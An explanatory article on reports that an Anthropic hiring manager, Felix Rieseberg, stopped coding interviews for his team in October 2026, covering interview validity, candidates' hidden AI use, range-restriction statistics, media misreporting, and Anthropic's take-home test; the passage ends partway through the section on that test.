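# Reports that Anthropic ended coding interviews in October 2026

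## What coding interviews test and how AI weakens them

In October 2026 Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, stopped giving coding interviews to candidates for his team. He announced the change on 27 October in *Hunger beats tenure* (2026), an essay of advice for junior engineers. The next day the newsletter Latent Space ran the headline *Anthropic ends Coding Interviews*, although Rieseberg had written only about his own team.

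In a coding interview, a job candidate writes code to solve a set problem, usually live and in under an hour. Microsoft pioneered the modern form in the 1990s, often using a whiteboard instead of a computer, and other large technology companies adopted it. The hiring manager, who is filling a post on their own team, has a large say in how the company assesses candidates, so one team can drop a stage that another keeps.

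### The usual stages

Few employers rely on a coding interview alone. According to Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #146*, interviews at Big Tech companies and sought-after startups have followed much the same pattern since 2010, with algorithm problems, system design and behavioural questions. Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, adds online assessments and take-home assignments to the list. For a senior engineering post, Amazon's *System Design Interview Prep* describes a 60-minute phone screening followed by five interviews of 55 minutes each, about five and a half hours in all.

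In the live algorithm problem, the candidate codes a solution to a short abstract puzzle while an interviewer watches. Engineers call these puzzles "LeetCode style", after a practice website that opened in 2015. A typical one gives a list of numbers and asks for two that add up to a given target. Checking every pair works, but a list of 10,000 numbers has about 50 million pairs. A stronger candidate goes through the list only once, checking whether a lookup table already holds the difference between the target and each number before adding that number to the table. The interviewer looks for whether the candidate finds the faster method and writes code that handles awkward inputs such as an empty list. Amazon expects code in correct syntax, not a sketch.

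The small practical task is closer to daily work. A candidate for a web team might get a half-finished page written with React, a widely used library for web interfaces, and have to add a search box that filters a list as the user types. Rieseberg's teams used small challenges of this sort in real code.

A take-home test is a programming task that candidates do alone, on their own computer, within a time limit. Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) describes one for performance engineers, who make software run faster. Candidates speed up code for a simulated accelerator, a specialised chip. The time limit was four hours at first and later two. Anthropic preferred this to a live interview because engineers seldom face a deadline of less than an hour, candidates can use their own editor with nobody watching, and 50 minutes is too short to understand an existing system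 and build tools to debug it.

In a system design interview, the candidate plans a large piece of software aloud and defends the choices, writing little or no code. When Rieseberg applied to Notion, which makes an app for notes and documents, in one interview he had to design a way for the app to work offline. At the software company Atlassian, this stage lasts 60 minutes. Interviewers choose from a set of structured questions, expect the candidate to talk through constraints such as reliability and cost, and adjust the difficulty of follow-up questions as the conversation goes on.

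Behavioural interviews cover what the candidate has done before, with questions like "Tell me about a project that failed, and what you did about it." Each interviewer at Amazon typically asks two or three such questions, on the theory that past behaviour indicates future success.

A newer format is the AI-assisted interview, a coding interview in which the candidate may or must use AI tools. *How is AI changing interview processes?*, by Aline Lerner, founder of the practice-interview company interviewing.io, includes an example from Amanda Richardson, chief executive of the interview-software company CoderPad. The candidate receives a code base of 1,000 to 2,000 lines and has a short time to add a feature. Lerner compares this to an open-book exam, which is not made easier by the book because the examiner sets harder questions.

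Employers had practical reasons for relying so heavily on coding interviews. One engineer can run one in an hour. Every candidate can be given the same problem, and Jacob Simon of the interview-preparation firm Exponent points out in LeadDev's *Think the technical interview is dead?* (2026) that a standard problem with a standard answer lets employers compare candidates like for like. Coding tests were also hard to bluff. People can inflate a CV or rehearse a story about leadership, but someone who cannot program will struggle to write a working program while an interviewer watches.

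Coding interviews had faults long before AI could pass them. Candidates memorised popular puzzles, and an industry of coaches emerged to help them. Romaniuk also cites experiments in which being watched raised candidates' stress and lowered their performance, so a live test partly measured composure.

### Signal and predictive validity

Recruiters use the word "signal" for information from an interview that helps tell stronger candidates from weaker ones. A question that everyone answers correctly or everyone fails gives no signal. People use the word loosely, for anything from a test score to a hunch.

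Predictive validity is the correlation between candidates' scores on a selection method and their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means that the scores predict performance no better than a lottery would, and a correlation of 1 means that they predict it perfectly. The table illustrates three values in between, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve and are linearly related.

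| Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer of two candidates is the better performer | Of 100 people hired from the top fifth of scores, how many belong to the better half of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.2 | 56% | about 61 |
| 0.4 | 63% | about 72 |

The middle column comes from the formula ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. At 0.2, the test is barely better than a coin toss for choosing between two particular people. Over a hundred hires, it still yields about eleven more good ones than random selection would, which may well justify an hour per candidate. Rieseberg says his coding interviews used to be a "weak but useful predictor", which fits these figures, though he gives no number.

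Predictive validity is hard to measure because an employer sees the later performance only of the people it hired. The low scorers are missing from the data, so the correlation between scores and performance is usually smaller among hires than it would be among all applicants. Researchers correct for this, but Romaniuk notes that later work found some of the older corrections too large.

A relevant topic does not make a question valid. Romaniuk checked 945 public practice questions and found that most of the knowledge in them has a plausible use in an ordinary software project, but that is no evidence that people who answer them well do the job well. A puzzle that no engineer meets at work can still predict performance if the people who solve it tend to reason well about real code.

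### Hidden AI use

AI can weaken a coding test in two ways that people often confuse. One is cheating, in which the candidate gives the problem to a chatbot and types out or reads aloud its answer, so the employer ends up grading the chatbot's work.

*How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring*, from The Pragmatic Engineer, describes an Interviewing.io experiment on how easily candidates can cheat without being caught. In 32 audio-only interviews, the company told candidates to use ChatGPT in secret and told interviewers to interview as normal. No interviewer reported noticing any cheating, and 81% of the candidates weren't worried about being caught. Lerner adds that cheats did about as well on LeetCode questions with a small twist as on questions copied word for word, though they mostly failed on fully custom questions. The experiment is from early 2024, and a camera would have made cheating harder,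 but the protection from custom questions depended on the limits of ChatGPT at the time. *Ghosts in the Interview Loop and Avoiding AI Taylorism* (Hatch, March 2026) describes once rigorous coding interviews as something a language model solves in seconds. AI-assisted cheating broke the coding rounds in 2025 at Hatch's employer, the network-monitoring company Cisco ThousandEyes.

The share of candidates who cheat is uncertain. Woven, which runs technical assessments, told The Pragmatic Engineer that it caught 7% to 25% of candidates using AI where the rules banned it, and was almost certainly missing some. Orosz reports a 2025 survey of 63 interviewers in which 81% of those at large technology companies had suspected a candidate of cheating with AI and 31% had caught one. Suspicion is a poor measure of cheating because a candidate who pauses to think looks much like one waiting for a chatbot.

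Even a small share of cheats can make a selective test much less useful. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 places, and ten applicants of ordinary ability secretly use AI and get top marks. Those ten take half of the places, which the employer might as well have filled at random.

Supervising coding interviews takes money and time, but it makes the score reflect the candidate's own work again. Lerner reports that Google finished a pilot of in-person interviews in October 2025, with a plan for two virtual interviews followed by three or four on site. A year later, TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) cited a survey by the jobs site ZipRecruiter in which around 70% of employers had moved their skills tests to proctored or in-person sessions.

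### A skill that has lost its value

AI also weakens a test when the job no longer calls for the skill being tested. The score is then of little use, even if the candidate followed the rules.

Engineers' work has changed because of coding agents, which are AI systems such as Claude Code that write, run and correct code over many steps from a person's instructions. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, reports in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* that all its engineers now spend most of the day steering teams of agents rather than typing code. Many interviews don't reflect this change. In *The LLM Gap in Staff+ Interviews*, Beckett (2026) describes applying for senior infrastructure jobs in the first quarter of 2026. Every employer expected candidates not to use AI in the interview, and hardly any asked how they would use it at work. Beckett agreed with the ban but thought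 the content was out of date, and compared asking a senior engineer to write routine code by hand to asking a structural engineer to calculate loads without software.

A team that builds web pages might test candidates remotely with a React task. If some candidates secretly use Claude and nearly everyone scores well, the team learns nothing from the scores. It could instead bring candidates into the office, give them a laptop with no internet connection and seat an engineer beside them. The scores would then spread out again and show who writes React well unaided. But if Claude writes the team's React, and the engineers spend their days deciding what to build and checking whether it works, the best unaided React programmer may be no better a hire than the fifth best. Rieseberg draws a comparison with assembly, the low-level language that compilers have long produced for programmers. An employer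 would learn very little about who will build good web pages from an assembly exam, however well supervised.

A little arithmetic shows why supervision cannot help here. If the score is related to job performance only through the skill that it measures, the predictive validity is a product:

validity = (correlation of score with skill) × (correlation of skill with performance)

In an invented example, the two factors start at 0.8 and 0.5, which gives a validity of 0.4. If cheating cuts the first factor to 0.4, the validity halves to 0.2, and supervision that restores the first factor also restores the validity. If everyone is honest but the job changes so that the second factor falls to 0.1, the validity drops to 0.08. Perfect supervision and a score that captures the skill exactly would then raise it only to 0.1.

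A test can still be useful after a model beats the candidates at it. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for many years, and a supervised tournament still ranks chess players. A coding test's usefulness depends on whether the job still requires the skill it measures, or something correlated with it, and people disagree about whether it does. Sarah Doughty of the recruitment firm Talentlab told LeadDev that managers want engineers to have baseline skills without AI, so that they notice when the AI is veering off course. Beckett criticizes interviews but makes a similar point about junior engineers, arguing that nobody can judge generated code well without first having written and debugged a good deal of code. Richardson could not think of a single team that no longer needed to know whether a candidate can code.

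If they are right, the formula misses that the skill matters up to a threshold and much less beyond it. A coding test would still be worth giving as a low bar that every candidate has to clear, but using scores to rank those who pass would be nearly pointless.

An employer can, in principle, tell whether candidates are cheating or the skill being tested has lost its value. Cheating makes remote scores cluster near the top and drop under supervision. If the skill has lost its value, supervised scores still vary widely, but high scorers do no better in the job a year later than low scorers. Checking this requires performance records for low scorers too, which a company that has hired only top scorers doesn't have.

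## What Felix Rieseberg changed on his team at Anthropic

Rieseberg leads engineering for Claude Code Desktop, which puts Anthropic's coding agent in a graphical app, and for Claude Cowork, a related tool for non-programming office work. In the podcast interview *Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg*, Hoffman says Rieseberg previously worked at Microsoft, Slack, Stripe and Notion, where he ran infrastructure for desktop and web. Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer* adds that he helped ship Slack's desktop app and is a core maintainer of Electron, an open-source framework for desktop apps that run on several operating systems.

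In his essay of 27 October, Rieseberg wrote that "this month" he had stopped asking candidates to do the traditional coding interview. He gave no exact date or number of candidates or open positions. His summary of the essay reads "The coding interview is dead, at least for my team at Anthropic", and IT之家's *编程面试已死* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes his post on X with the same limit to his team. His only broader claim is a prediction that the coding interview will not come back.

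Rieseberg did not define "traditional", but his examples are small coding challenges in real code and "a little React challenge". TechSpot, however, described the round as LeetCode puzzles, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic团队宣布取消编程面试* (2026), another Chinese report, described memorised algorithms and whiteboard coding. Engineers have long complained that such puzzles are nothing like the job. A React task is a fairly realistic test for people who will build Electron apps, because those apps run on web technology. Rieseberg dropped that kind of test too, which is a bigger step than giving up puzzles.

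Rieseberg announced no change to system design or behavioural interviews in the essay. The word "traditional" also does not rule out an AI-assisted interview, though he did not say he plans one.

### What he looks at for now

Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement. TechSpot reports that for now he reads applicants' résumés and portfolios, looking for small prototypes that show signs of taste, empathy and principled thinking. He has also invited other managers to suggest a better method. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, replied on X that she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents, because she learns more about their coding skills that way.

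A prototype is a small working version of an idea. By empathy Rieseberg probably means empathy for users, since he writes elsewhere in the essay that newcomers understand what a product is like to use better than experienced people do. Taste and principled thinking are harder to define, and TechSpot mentions no scoring scheme for any of the three. Two interviewers may well disagree on whether a prototype shows taste, though they would usually agree on whether a search box they watched a candidate build works.

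The criteria resemble what Rieseberg values in engineers who already have a job. His essay advises junior engineers to build a working prototype of one ambitious idea without waiting for approval, and a portfolio may show whether an applicant has done something like that. For now, he has dropped coding interviews and relies more on portfolios, which he probably had already, since employers usually read them before inviting anyone to an interview.

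Neither he nor Anthropic seems to have said anything further in public about the change by early December 2026.

### The argument

Rieseberg's case against coding interviews takes up two short paragraphs. It has three premises:

1. Coding interviews used to be a weak but useful predictor of success on his teams.
2. Claude is now better at the tasks in them.
3. His most effective engineers succeed however well or badly they do on such tests.

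He concludes that the coding interview "no longer provides signal".

Rieseberg objects that the skill being tested has lost its value, not that candidates cheat. He compares the React challenge to a quiz on assembly, which would be useless to him even if every candidate took it honestly. IT之家 attributes another reason to him, that interview results now reflect the AI's ability more than the candidate's judgement, product taste and teamwork. That reason would better fit a concern about cheating, but he does not give it in his case against the tests.

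The premise about Claude is easy to believe because an older model, Claude Opus 4, had already outscored most applicants on Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers. The title of Cawley (2026), *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews*, presents Claude's superiority as the whole reason for the decision. But that superiority alone is no reason to drop a test, just as strong chess programs are no reason to stop ranking human players, because Claude's score is not part of the calculation of a test's predictive validity.

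Rieseberg's conclusion follows from Claude's ability only if his engineers now leave this kind of work to Claude and nothing else the test measures matters much in the work that remains. His comparison with assembly quizzes also depends on people handing over the work. Those quizzes became pointless for most jobs because programmers stopped writing assembly. If nobody had used compilers, the quizzes would have stayed as useful as before, however good the compilers were.

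His engineers plausibly leave most of the coding to Claude. It is less clear that nothing else in the test matters, because Rieseberg valued the tests for showing who could "quickly define problems and find elegant solutions". Someone who directs a coding agent still has to define the problem and recognise an elegant solution among several that merely work. He could answer that a small React challenge never measured much of this, since the interviewer had already defined the problem. In that case, the tests mostly picked out people who had a skill Claude now supplies, writing code fluently.

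### What a manager can see among the people hired

Rieseberg's argument depends heavily on his premise about his most effective engineers, because it is the only one based on how people have turned out in the job. He writes that he sees comparatively new engineers overtake people who are "probably better coders" and have been around much longer. He published no interview scores, hiring numbers or performance ratings. The word "probably" suggests that he is relying on his impression of how well his colleagues code, not on recorded scores.

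Such cases are common even when a test helps predict job performance. If test scores and performance have a correlation of 0.4, the lower scorer of two applicants is the better performer 37% of the time, so a manager with a few dozen engineers would see many weaker coders outperform stronger ones.

Looking only at the most effective people is also misleading. Suppose a team of 40 has 20 engineers who did well in the coding interview and 20 who barely passed, and that six of the ten most effective engineers come from the first group and four from the second. Then 30% of the strong scorers became top engineers, against 20% of the weak ones. A manager who thinks only about those ten sees both kinds of people succeed, and might reasonably feel that the interview made no difference.

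"Impact" is also a matter of judgement. Rieseberg admires engineers who build something new that leadership notices. If coding skill helps mainly in less visible ways, such as catching a bad change before it reaches users, a manager who thinks of impact as new products will tend to miss the benefit.

The more serious problem is that he sees only people Anthropic hired, many of them presumably after passing tests like these. Because the low scorers are missing, the correlation he sees is weaker than the real one, and can be much weaker. Statisticians call this range restriction.

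Suppose that 1,000 job applicants take a coding interview, and their scores correlate 0.4 with how well they would perform. The employer hires the 100 with the highest scores. As in the earlier table, scores and performance follow a bell curve and are linearly related.

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, and we can choose units in which it is 1 for the scores of all applicants. Everyone in the top tenth scored at least 1.28 above the average. Most of them cluster just over that line, with a few far above it, so the standard deviation of scores among the hires is only 0.41. Their performance still varies almost as much as that of all applicants (0.93 against 1), because most of the difference between one engineer and another has nothing to do with the score. The correlation among the hires follows from this formula:

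correlation among hires = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the standard deviation of scores among the hires divided by that among all applicants. With *r* = 0.4 and *u* = 0.41, the numerator is about 0.165 and the denominator about 0.93, so the correlation among the hires is about 0.18.

The interview has worked well, since an engineer at the average level of these hires would outperform about 76% of the applicants. If the employer had picked 100 applicants at random, the average hire would have been no better than the average applicant. But between two of the hires, the one with the higher interview score will be the better engineer only about 55% of the time. On a team of 20, there is nearly a one in four chance that the correlation between scores and performance will be zero or negative by luck, which would make the interview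 look worthless.

The effect occurs even when the employer is not extremely selective. The next table varies the share of applicants hired while keeping the correlation among all applicants at 0.4.

| Share of applicants hired, from the top score down | Correlation between score and performance among the hires |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| Top half | 0.25 |
| Top fifth | 0.20 |
| Top tenth | 0.18 |
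| Top twentieth | 0.16 |

Anthropic is probably near the bottom of this table. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Keeps Passing Its Own Company's Job Interview*, more than 1,000 people have taken its take-home test for performance engineers, and dozens of them, or a few per cent, now work at the company. The test was for a different team, and applicants also had to pass other interviews, so the figure is only a rough guide to how selective Rieseberg's team is.

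Those other interviews make his evidence even harder to interpret. Suppose the employer gives equal weight to the coding score and a combined score from the other interviews, then hires the top tenth of candidates by total. Someone with a weak coding score is hired only if they do very well in the other interviews, so the weak coders on the team tend to have other unusual strengths. If the two scores are unrelated and each correlates 0.4 with performance among all candidates, the coding score's correlation with performance among the hires is only about 0.10.

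The correlation between coding score and performance among the hires can even be negative. If the coding score correlates 0.3 with performance among applicants and the other score 0.5, the correlation for the coding score among the hires is about −0.05. Hired engineers who did badly in the coding interview would then be, on average, very slightly better at the job than their colleagues. The employer would still hire better people with the coding interview than without it, because the total score predicts performance better than the other interviews do alone.

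Rieseberg's observation would also be correct if coding skill matters only up to a threshold and everyone on his team is above it. But that would support testing whether candidates meet the threshold rather than having no test.

These calculations show that he would have seen much the same thing on his team whether or not his tests still worked in October 2026, but they do not show that the tests worked.

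### Whether the job has changed

Range restriction can hide a correlation only if one exists. The figure of 0.4 is an assumption, and even a well-measured figure from a few years ago would describe engineers who wrote most of their code themselves. The best reply to the objection is that the old correlation may no longer apply if the job has changed enough.

There is good evidence that the job has changed at Anthropic. On an earlier podcast, transcribed in thetranscriptdesk's *Anthropic Just Changed Software Again*, Rieseberg called execution "essentially free now" and said that his team, given ten ideas, can try all ten and see which it likes best. Latent Space reports that a small group directing several copies of Claude Code had Claude Cowork, one of his products, ready in about a week and a half. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, July 2026) reports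 that Claude Tag, which lets people work with Claude inside Slack, was landing 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests (proposed changes to a code base).

A count of pull requests doesn't measure how much human thought went into each one. Someone may have spent a morning working out what to ask for, or found a serious fault in the agent's first attempt. Anthropic also sells coding agents, so its staff have a commercial reason to stress how much the agents do. But Elicit, which sells a research assistant, describes the same shift among its own engineers, so Anthropic's account is hard to dismiss as marketing.

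There is less evidence for the further claim that coding skill no longer correlates with good performance. Elicit changed its interviews substantially in response to agents, but it holds that the main question from its older interviews, whether the candidate understands the code, still applies. Rieseberg was more cautious on the podcast than in the essay, saying he expected the required skills to shift "slightly", from speaking the computer's language to speaking human language.

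Rieseberg says the tests once predicted success on his teams, which also consisted only of people who had passed the hiring process. If he could see a link then and cannot see one now, range restriction alone does not explain the difference, unless Anthropic selects more strictly than his earlier employers did.

No manager could see a change of this size. If the correlation between scores and performance has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1 among all applicants, it would have fallen from about 0.18 to about 0.04 among the top tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level, a company would need scores and performance records for more than 800 hires from before the change and as many from after it. Rieseberg may well be right, but if so it is because of what he knows about the work his engineers now do, since his impressions of who succeeded can add very little.

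A company could investigate this by giving every candidate the coding interview for a while, ignoring the scores when hiring, and comparing them with job performance a year later. Each candidate would spend an hour on a test that the company suspects is useless, and a small team would need years to collect enough cases. Now that Rieseberg has dropped the interview, he will probably hire some people who would have failed it. His evidence so far doesn't include such people, and without scores he won't be able to identify them.

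## How the change was reported, and the claim that coding is solved

Rieseberg published his essay on 27 October, and outlets in English, Chinese, French and Spanish covered it over the following days. Several of them reported one manager's decision as Anthropic's. On 2 November Laurie Voss, a co-founder of the software registry npm who blogs as Seldo, wrote in *A proposal* (Seldo, 2026) that the change was "frequently mis-reported as being a whole-company policy".

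### Whom the reports credited

The Spanish site Qué! and the French programming site Developpez.com also covered the story, as the English and Chinese outlets had, in *Anthropic deja de pedir programación en las entrevistas* (2026) and *Un responsable technique d'Anthropic déclare que l'entretien de programmation est mort* respectively. The table shows who dropped the interviews according to each headline and according to the article or summary printed with it.

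| Outlet | Date | Headline | Text or summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Space | 28 October | Anthropic | A hiring manager |
| IT之家 | 28 October | Anthropic | Rieseberg's team |
| 凤凰网 | 28 October | "Anthropic team" | Rieseberg's team |
| TechSpot | 30 October | A manager | Rieseberg's team only |
| Cawley, for TechRadar | 31 October | A hiring manager | Nobody named; asks if the traditional coding interview is ending |
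| Qué! | 1 November | Anthropic | Anthropic's "head of engineering" |
| Developpez.com | Undated | A technical manager | Anthropic, as "about to" drop the practice |

The Latent Space item appeared in AINews, its news digest, under the byline of Shawn Wang, who writes as swyx. Its full headline was *Anthropic ends Coding Interviews: "Hunger beats tenure"*, and the subtitle was "Since coding is solved, why code for the job?" In the short item, Wang quotes two passages from the essay, adds "Enough said", and lists Rieseberg's five pieces of advice for junior engineers, from putting business impact ahead of the backlog to using a newcomer's fresh perspective.

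A careful reader of the item could tell that one person had made the change, because the first passage quotes Rieseberg: "As a hiring manager at Anthropic, I stopped". But Wang cut the sentences between the two passages, including the one about what used to predict success "on my teams", and did not quote the summary that limits the change to Rieseberg's team. The last sentence he kept starts with "Our most impactful builders", and under that headline "our" seems to refer to Anthropic.

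IT之家 published its article about six and a half hours after the essay went up. According to its headline, Anthropic declared that coding problems can no longer screen programmers, though the article quotes Rieseberg's limit in full. The 凤凰网 headline is ambiguous because Chinese has no articles, so "Anthropic团队" can mean a team at Anthropic or the whole Anthropic team. Readers can tell which is meant only from the text.

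Job titles caused some of the confusion. "Hiring manager" can sound like someone in charge of all hiring, and Developpez.com called Rieseberg the company's head of recruitment ("responsable du recrutement de l'entreprise"). Qué! called him head of engineering for all of Anthropic, though he leads engineering for only some of its products. Someone in either role might well be able to change interviews across the company, so a reader who believed the title had little reason to doubt the rest of the report.

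TechSpot reported the scope of the change best. Its article ends by noting that Rieseberg dropped the coding round only for his own team and that applicants to other Anthropic teams will probably still face one. The headline is less exact about the reason, saying that Claude beats "most applicants". Rieseberg writes in his essay only that Claude is better at the exercises. The comparison with most applicants matches what Anthropic has published about its take-home test, which the article also describes.

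Cawley's headline also credits a hiring manager. The Register apparently did too, since the web address of its 28 October story contains the words "anthropic engineer declares the coding interview dead". According to TechSpot, Nicole Bachaud, an economist at ZipRecruiter, told The Register that technology employers are still the most likely to test applicants' skills.

The mistake affects more than the people preparing for an interview at Anthropic. A company-wide decision to drop coding interviews would be fairly strong evidence that they had stopped working, because Anthropic would presumably have looked at results from many teams first. Rieseberg's decision is weaker evidence, because it reflects what one experienced manager has seen on his own teams.

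### What "solved" could mean

The phrase "coding is solved" is Wang's. Rieseberg's closest statement is "Execution isn't expensive anymore", which is about cost. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, had already said on Lenny's Podcast in February 2026 that coding was largely solved, at least for the kind of programming he does.

People who say coding is solved may mean that AI beats humans at short set problems, that AI writes most of a company's code, or that AI can do all of a software engineer's work. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal, and so does their relevance to interviews.

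Wang's question only makes sense if he means that AI writes most of the code. AI beating people at set problems would not by itself make a test of people useless. And if AI could do all of an engineer's work, the obvious question would be why Rieseberg is still hiring engineers and why Anthropic interviews them at all.

### Short set problems

This claim is true of the tests that Rieseberg dropped, and it was probably true well before October 2026. In January, Anthropic warned that a take-home test that separates candidates well today "may be trivially solved by models tomorrow". By then Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, had beaten most applicants at Anthropic's own take-home test. That test involved speeding up code for a specialised chip, which is much harder than a small React challenge.

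But a set problem leaves out much of the job. When an interview asks for a search box that filters a list as the user types, somebody has already decided that the page needs one, picked out the relevant code and settled what counts as finished. At work, an engineer might first have to discover that customers cannot find their old documents, then decide that search would help them more than folders, and later notice that the filter freezes the page for the one customer with 50,000 documents. Claude can help with all of this, but its score on the set problem isn't evidence of how well it would do this work alone.

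### Most of a company's code

金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item that an AI system compiled from third-party data, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code base in September 2026. It attributes the figure to Anthropic's amended S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. On the day of Rieseberg's essay, LeMagIT, a human-edited French trade publication, also reported the 90% figure, but the headline of its article, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), applies it to Claude's code, which is narrower than the whole company's code base.

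Anthropic does not seem to have published a company-wide figure for October. Katelyn Lesse leads platform engineering, a group of about 200 people that looks after Anthropic's core services and developer tools. On 20 October she told a conference that Claude writes all of the team's code. *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026) reports her remark in Chinese, which translates back into English as "really all of it".

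Such percentages depend on what is counted. The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave two earlier in 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering the production code base, which runs the company's products and services, and Anthropic's leaders estimated the share at more than 90% when they included scripts and experimental code. 杨 dates the 80% figure to May and says it counts lines of code. The September figure is for "contributions to the code base", which might be either of these measures or a new one, so the figures don't establish that the share rose from 80% to 90% over the summer.

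Counting lines and counting changes can also give very different results. Suppose an engineer makes nine 20-line fixes by hand and has Claude add 5,000 lines of automated tests in a single change. Claude has then written 97% of the lines and made 10% of the changes. The 65% that Willison reports for the Claude Code team is a share of changes (pull requests), so it does not conflict with a company-wide figure of 90%, and nobody can convert one into the other without the underlying data.

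The figures for total output are stranger. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped an average of eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder quotes the company's warning that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". For the third quarter, 金融界 reports more than 45 times the 2024 level per engineer. That is more than a fivefold rise in three months, and the amount of work done can hardly have grown that much. Agents may have started to write much longer code, or Anthropic may have changed what it counts.

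A rough calculation suggests that the 45-fold increase and the 90% share do not fit together very well either. Say an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024, almost all by hand, since Claude's share was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. At 45 times that level, the engineer now contributes 4,500 lines a day. If Claude wrote 90% of them, the engineer would be writing 450 lines by hand, more than four times as many as before. Anthropic's staff describe writing less code by hand, and one of them told the company that it had been about five months since they last wrote any code. For handwritten code to stay at its 2024 level, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. "More than 90%" allows for that, but the two figures may also count different things.

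By any of these counts, Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but the same may not be true at other companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies the company because it has reshaped its work around AI so thoroughly, and presents it as a possible leading indicator for the rest of the economy. An employer whose engineers still write half of their code themselves would need a separate argument for dropping its coding interviews.

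### All of an engineer's work

Lesse's team shows that having Claude write all of the code is different from having it do all of the work. According to 杨, the engineers still design the systems and verify the results, while Claude does the coding. When the team moved a large code base from Python to Rust, another programming language, people designed the checks to confirm that the new version worked as it should. Agents then wrote the components and did much of the detailed monitoring and checking.

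Anthropic lets agents repair tests with no human involved. It is still working out how to let them change the main code base without one, and Lesse says engineering managers are very cautious about this. So even where Claude writes all the code, Anthropic wants a person involved before it reaches the product. This may partly reflect caution about rare, serious failures rather than a general weakness in Claude's code, but looking out for such failures is also part of an engineer's job.

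Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, explains how the company tried to measure the share of its AI research and development that AI carries out. The company rated Claude as taking the lead in 26% of this work and as fully autonomous in none of it, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). Research and development on AI models includes much that a web developer never does, so the 26% doesn't estimate how much of a React job Claude could take over. It does show that Claude can write most of a company's code without leading most of its work, since in the same month Claude wrote over 90% of the code at Anthropic and led about a quarter of the research and development.

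The limit at Anthropic is now often people's time. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", such as building tools that make it easier to see what the agents are doing. This work would be unnecessary if the agents could safely run unwatched. The researchers also found that hiring managers across the company increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation, which suggests that others there share Rieseberg's priorities, even if his decision to drop the interview is unusual.

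Outside Anthropic, the coding company Cognition launched a benchmark on 27 October, the day of Rieseberg's essay. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the benchmark, which grades changes written by AI on whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the code, would merge them. This is a stricter test than whether the code runs, because a maintainer may reject a working change that duplicates something the project already has or that the next person to edit it will struggle to follow. Wang mentioned FrontierCode's new version in the first paragraph under his subtitle about coding being solved.

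A model that often fails such a test could still write more than 90% of a company's code, because merged code includes only the attempts that people accepted. Suppose an engineer asks Claude for a change, rejects two versions and merges the third. Claude wrote all of the merged code even though two of its three attempts failed, and its share of the code doesn't reflect the engineer's judgment in identifying those two.

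Cherny is confident about AI coding but says engineers still have work to do. When people on X asked early in 2026 why Anthropic was still advertising engineering jobs if Claude wrote the code, he replied that someone has to prompt Claude, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next. He did not promise that everyone would keep their job. In a Fortune article that discussed his comparison of AI coding with the printing press, Munis (2026) quotes him as expecting the transition to be "very disruptive" and "painful for a lot of people".

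Cherny has a commercial interest in this message, but his list agrees with what Lesse says about platform engineering and with what hiring managers told Wilmers and colleagues. A React challenge doesn't directly test anything on his list, though it may still test the ability to judge generated code, which prompting depends on.

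## Anthropic's take-home test and the Claude models that passed it

Anthropic's performance engineering team ran into the same problem as Rieseberg in the spring of 2025, well over a year before he dropped his coding interviews. The team kept its take-home test and rewrote it twice. Tristan Hume, who designed all three versions, describes this in the article Anthropic published in January 2026.

In November 2023 the company was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus. It was spending much more on accelerators than before and had too few people who could use them efficiently. Hume posted on Twitter asking interested engineers to email, and more promising people replied than the usual interviews could handle. He spent two weeks designing a test to screen them.

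### Speeding up a program on a simulated chip

At a company that runs thousands of chips, a performance engineer who cuts a program's running time by 10% frees roughly a tenth of the chips for other work. Anthropic's job advert *Performance Engineer, GPU* (2025) gives a salary range of $280,000 to $850,000 and lists work such as writing kernels (the small programs that run on the chip itself) and reducing the time lost moving data to and from memory.

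The take-home test is a small version of this job. Candidates get a program that works but is slow, and rewrite it to use fewer clock cycles, the basic time steps of a chip. The program runs on a chip simulated in Python, so the score does not depend on the speed of the candidate's computer. The simulated chip has features similar to those of Google's AI accelerators.

The program sends a batch of items through a branching tree in steps. The investment firm Paradigm hosts a leaderboard for a public version of the test. Its *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes a standard case with 256 items and 16 rounds, which makes 4,096 steps. Documentation hosted by Mintlify lists the public starting program at 147,734 cycles, or about 36 per step.

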